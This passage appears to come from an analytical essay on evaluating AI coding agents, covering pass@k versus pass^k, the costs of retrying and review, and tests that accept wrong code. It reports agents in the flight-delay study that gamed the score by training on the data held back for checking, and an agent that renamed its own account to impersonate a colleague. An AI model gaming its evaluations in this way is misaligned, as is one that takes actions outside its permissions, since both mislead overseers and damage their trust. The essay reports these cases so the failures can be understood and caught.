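| Steady, no visible pattern | every attempt at 10 tasks scattered across the project | 0 | 75% |
| Erratic | a random quarter of attempts at every task | 0.19 | 94% |

Comparing the two steady assistants would show whether a visible pattern helps, a question Bansal and colleagues studied with Marvin. Comparing the erratic assistant with the steady one that has no visible pattern would isolate the effect of run-to-run variation. Developers who never retried could not tell those two apart, because both would fail without warning on a quarter of first attempts. If developers retried, the erratic assistant would solve more tasks, and they might prefer it.

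The researchers could build all three assistants from one agent. They would collect many attempts at each task beforehand, sort them into passes and failures, and show each developer a stored pass or failure as needed. The assistants would then write in the same style and work at the same speed. But stored attempts can't respond to a developer's corrections, so this design would leave out much of how people use an assistant.

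Live models would allow a normal conversation. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would suit this comparison because they have nearly equal pass@1 on Thinkingbox but very different consistency. However, Thinkingbox tests business workflows, so the researchers would first have to find a pair with the same pattern on programming tasks. The two models would also differ in speed and in how they explain their work, and either could affect trust. A careful study might use stored attempts to isolate the cause and live models to check that the effect also appears in ordinary work.

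A study of this question would primarily measure how many tasks developers delegate, how long they spend checking each result, and how often they accept wrong code or reject correct code. Developers' stated trust would be worth recording too, mainly to see whether it changes with the other measures.

Suppose the share of tasks that developers delegate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people. By the 16σ²/Δ² rule used earlier to compare agents, such a study would need about 64 developers for each assistant, or 192 in total, to detect a 10-point difference between two assistants. Giving each developer more tasks would reduce the noise only partly, because some people delegate more than others whatever assistant they use.

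Each developer would also need enough time to discover the pattern. The worker described above needed about 45 rounds, with immediate feedback after each, to learn a simple rule about small circles. Forty programming tasks may be too few for a developer to notice that an assistant fails in one part of a project, unless the researchers describe the pattern at the start.

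## When does peak success matter more, and when does consistency?

Which matters more depends mainly on the consequences of a failed attempt. An erratic agent can try again if an automatic test catches every failure. But if a person has to find the failures, an agent that fails predictably may save more work than one that can eventually solve every task.

A simple calculation can illustrate this, using the chance that an attempt succeeds and the costs of making an attempt, checking it, accepting a faulty result and having a developer write the code by hand instead. Suppose a developer's time costs $1 a minute, an attempt costs $1, writing the code by hand takes 50 minutes ($50), and faulty code that gets into the project costs $200 to find and repair. These values are invented, but $1 an attempt is plausible. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the average cost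 of a run between $0.45 and $10.67 at list prices, depending on the model and harness.

### When a test catches every failure

Model B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so with a free and dependable test it needs an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts per task. At $1 per attempt, B solves all ten tasks for an average of $16.67. Model A always solves eight of the ten and never solves the other two. One attempt at each task costs $10, and the developer then spends $100 writing the other two by hand, for a total of $110. A would be cheaper only if writing a task by hand cost less than $3.33.

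B averages 1.67 attempts only if it stops at the first one that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated this policy on competition programming problems. Stopping at the first accepted program solved about as many problems as always using the whole budget, and it cost 5% to 25% less.

### When a person has to check

Now suppose there is no test, and a developer has to review each attempt. If a review costs c dollars and catches every fault, B costs (1 + c)/0.6 dollars per task. A's cost depends on whether the developer knows which tasks A can't solve. If they do, they can write those two by hand and accept the other eight without review, for a total of $108 for all ten tasks.

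| Cost of one review | B, reviewed until correct | A, weak tasks known, rest unreviewed | A, weak tasks known, rest reviewed | A, weak tasks unknown, all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $17 | $108 | $108 | $110 |
| $5 | $100 | $108 | $148 | $160 |
| $10 | $183 | $108 | $188 | $210 |
| $20 | $350 | $108 | $268 | $310 |

If the developer can recognise A's failures, A, the steadier model, becomes a better choice than B once the review cost c exceeds $5.48, or about five and a half minutes of the developer's time. This is the point where 16.67 × (1 + c) equals 108. If the developer knows A's weak tasks but still reviews the rest, the threshold is $10.54. If A's failures look just like its successes, the threshold is $14, more than twice what it is when the failures are recognisable.

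Whether skipping the review makes sense depends on the $200 cost of repairing an accepted fault. Accepting B's first attempt without review costs an average of $81 ($1 plus a 40% chance of a $200 repair), which is more than the $50 cost of writing the code by hand. For A, the risk is that the developer has misjudged which tasks are safe. If 2% of the tasks judged safe fail, a review saves $150 (the $200 repair minus the $50 for writing the code by hand) 2% of the time, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than $3. Without reviews, these failures add $32 to A's total and move the switching point from $5.48 to $7.40.

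A developer also has to learn where A fails, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did, and on a short project the savings may not outweigh that effort.

### Tests that pass wrong code

Real tests are neither free of gaps nor always right about correct code. Iyengar derives how often an agent ends up with a correct program when it makes N attempts and submits one of those that the tests accept, chosen at random. Let t be the chance that the tests accept a correct program and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. The chance that they accept any given attempt is s = tp + f(1 − p), and

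chance of submitting a correct program = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor, the chance that at least one attempt is accepted, approaches 1. The first factor, the share of accepted programs that are correct, stays the same. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. For model B, 94% of accepted programs are then correct. On a task that an agent solves only 5% of the time, 34% of accepted programs are correct.

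This can reverse the preference even when testing is free. With the same costs as before, if A's weak tasks are known, B becomes more expensive than A once the tests accept more than about 7% of wrong programs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval's short Python problems. They let models retry until a program passed the ordinary tests, then used a much larger test suite to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, giving up scored 0, and a wrong program lost a penalty that they varied from 0 to 8 points. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even though extra attempts lost no points in themselves. (The dollar values used here correspond to a penalty of 3.) With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. Easy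 problems pass within a few tries, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where wrong programs are more common.

Stroebl and colleagues found that code that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. Iyengar found that wrong code from stronger models was more likely to pass. On HumanEval, 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B passed the tests, compared with 31% from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong. For a model that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, 12% of the passing programs are wrong. A team that switches to a better model should therefore expect fewer errors, but its old tests may catch a smaller share of them.

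Tests for larger projects have gaps too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to add harder tests to SWE-bench Verified. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, *SWE-ABS* attributes 47% of the rejections to logic errors and 35% to incomplete fixes. Some of the rejected patches may still have been valid. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details specific to the reference repair, and the researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. If 20% of accepted patches were wrong, the expected loss per accepted patch would be $40 at the costs used here, almost as much as the cost of writing the code by hand.

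Even code that behaves correctly may not be good enough to merge. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. About half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests would not have been merged. This figure is adjusted because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human-written patches. Some of the rejections concerned style or project standards, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. Even a developer with a good test suite will often have to spend time reviewing the result.

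The agent's own tests are a weak substitute. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 attempts in which agents submitted incorrect engineering code. In 73%, the agent's tests covered too little, and in 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code.

A verifier can also reject correct work. Iyengar used results from an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench tasks in a single attempt. Filtering its patches with a language-model judge lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The filter could still be useful where a faulty patch would do serious harm, since it also rejects incorrect patches.

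### Damage, delay and chains of steps

A failed attempt can do damage that retrying doesn't undo. An agent that works in an isolated copy of a project can start again from a clean copy, but one that changes a live database, publishes a package or sends an email often can't reverse what it did. B makes 6.67 failed attempts on average while solving ten tasks. It loses its advantage over A if each failure does more than $13.70 of damage, even when checking is free and perfect.

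*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up, then sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Restarting the agent would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments.

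They had a language model analyse 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the mistake would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Failures may also give no warning. In the Thinkingbox business tests, Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts made valid changes to the company's records and ended without raising an error.

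Retrying is also less attractive when delay matters. B needs more than three attempts on 6% of tasks, which is fine overnight but may be a problem for a developer waiting at an editor. Running five attempts at once avoids most of the wait and solves 99% of tasks, but it costs $5 per task instead of $1.67.

When a job consists of several steps that must all succeed, the timing of the checks matters most. B has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten steps right in a row. If a test runs only at the end and B starts over after each failure, it needs about 165 runs, or more than 1,600 steps. With a dependable test after every step, it needs about 17 steps. Checking early also suits the way agents fail. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through and became visible much later.

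pass^k doesn't measure success on such a chain unless every step is the same task. Model A has a pass^10 of 0.80, but if someone picks ten steps at random from tasks like these, the chance that A can solve all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. For a chain of different tasks, the relevant number is pass@1 raised to the number of steps, and consistency on each task makes no difference.

### Keeping the best of several attempts

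Sometimes all the attempts work but differ in quality. For the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the result of rejecting programs that broke the data rules and keeping the remaining one with the best development score. The table gives that program's AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, on the hidden flights.

| Attempts | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
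| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raised the median by 0.0081, with a 95% interval from 0.0063 to 0.0098. The worst results improved more than the best ones, so extra attempts mainly protect against an unlucky run. Three attempts cost about $2 and ten cost about $8, not counting the work of checking whether the attempts broke any rules.

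That check is essential because the seven highest scores of the 312 runs came from programs that broke the rules. Five runs trained on the flights meant for checking progress and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. Another five runs computed features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch. Such a program might behave differently in use, when flights arrive one at a time.

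Choosing on score alone would select one of these violations whenever any turned up, and more attempts make that more likely. Three runs drawn at random from the 312 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one of the top seven, and ten runs would have about a 20% chance.

The score was accurate, since choosing on the hidden flights instead of the development data would have given the same medians. But it measured only the quality of the predictions, so even a more precise score could not have detected a broken rule. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend rejecting results that break a rule before ranking the rest, or making violations impossible, for example by letting agents see only a score and not the answers for the development flights.

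The benefit may be smaller in practice. On flights from the following year, keeping the best of three runs raised the median by only 0.0022. The researchers also chose this selection policy after scoring the runs.

### Which score suits which use

The costs suggest a different score for each way of using an agent:

| Use | Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a strong automatic test, up to five attempts | pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
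| One attempt, no retry | pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The same job five times, unattended | pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Predicting whether a repeat will end the same way | within-task variance | 0 | 0.24 |

The value of k should match the number of attempts the team would actually make. Within-task variance should be reported with pass@1, because variance is also low when an assistant fails a task every time.

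Anthropic's guide similarly recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as those that deal with customers. It says pass@1 is often the most interesting score for coding. The guide also separates tests of an agent's new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that the agent can still do its old tasks and should stay near 100%. pass^k suits the regression tests better because even an occasional failure there is a warning.

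In one of the guide's illustrations, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by ten attempts, and an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row 42% of the time. This is true only for models like B, which have the same chance of success on every task.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents in production and pass^k the appropriate measure, because such agents must work on the first attempt without supervision. But pass@1 is the measure of first-attempt success. pass^k becomes the right measure when the same job recurs and every run has to succeed. The paper's example, which it attributes to empirical testing, is an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task would have exactly these scores, so they look more like a worked example than a measurement.

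Other authors use the same words differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, calls pass@1 "reliability" and pass@k "capability, or coverage". It advises choosing the score that fits the claim and not switching between them to make a result look better. B is 60% reliable by this definition, but hardly reliable by that of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who use the word to mean succeeding every time.

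Jarmak's position in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is close to Anthropic's: of the two scores, "neither is universally correct". A supervised team that can choose among several results may use pass@k, while work that has to finish without help should be judged by pass^k. Jarmak would set k according to the harm one failed run could do, the variation seen in a pilot and the budget. A larger k gives the verifier more chances to fail a correct attempt. If a release test has ten tasks with five runs each and the verifier wrongly fails 1% of correct attempts, a perfect agent would have at least one failure about 40% of the time.

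Jarmak also advises against retrying unless something outside the model, such as a failed test or a compiler error, has provided new information. This advice seems to conflict with pass@k, which assumes independent attempts. A blind retry works 60% of the time for model B, so waiting for new information could mean missing an easy success. Blind retries never work for model A, so only new information could help. The conflict is smaller in practice, because a developer who has a test to choose among attempts can also give its error messages to the agent. Without a test, a blind retry only produces another program to review.
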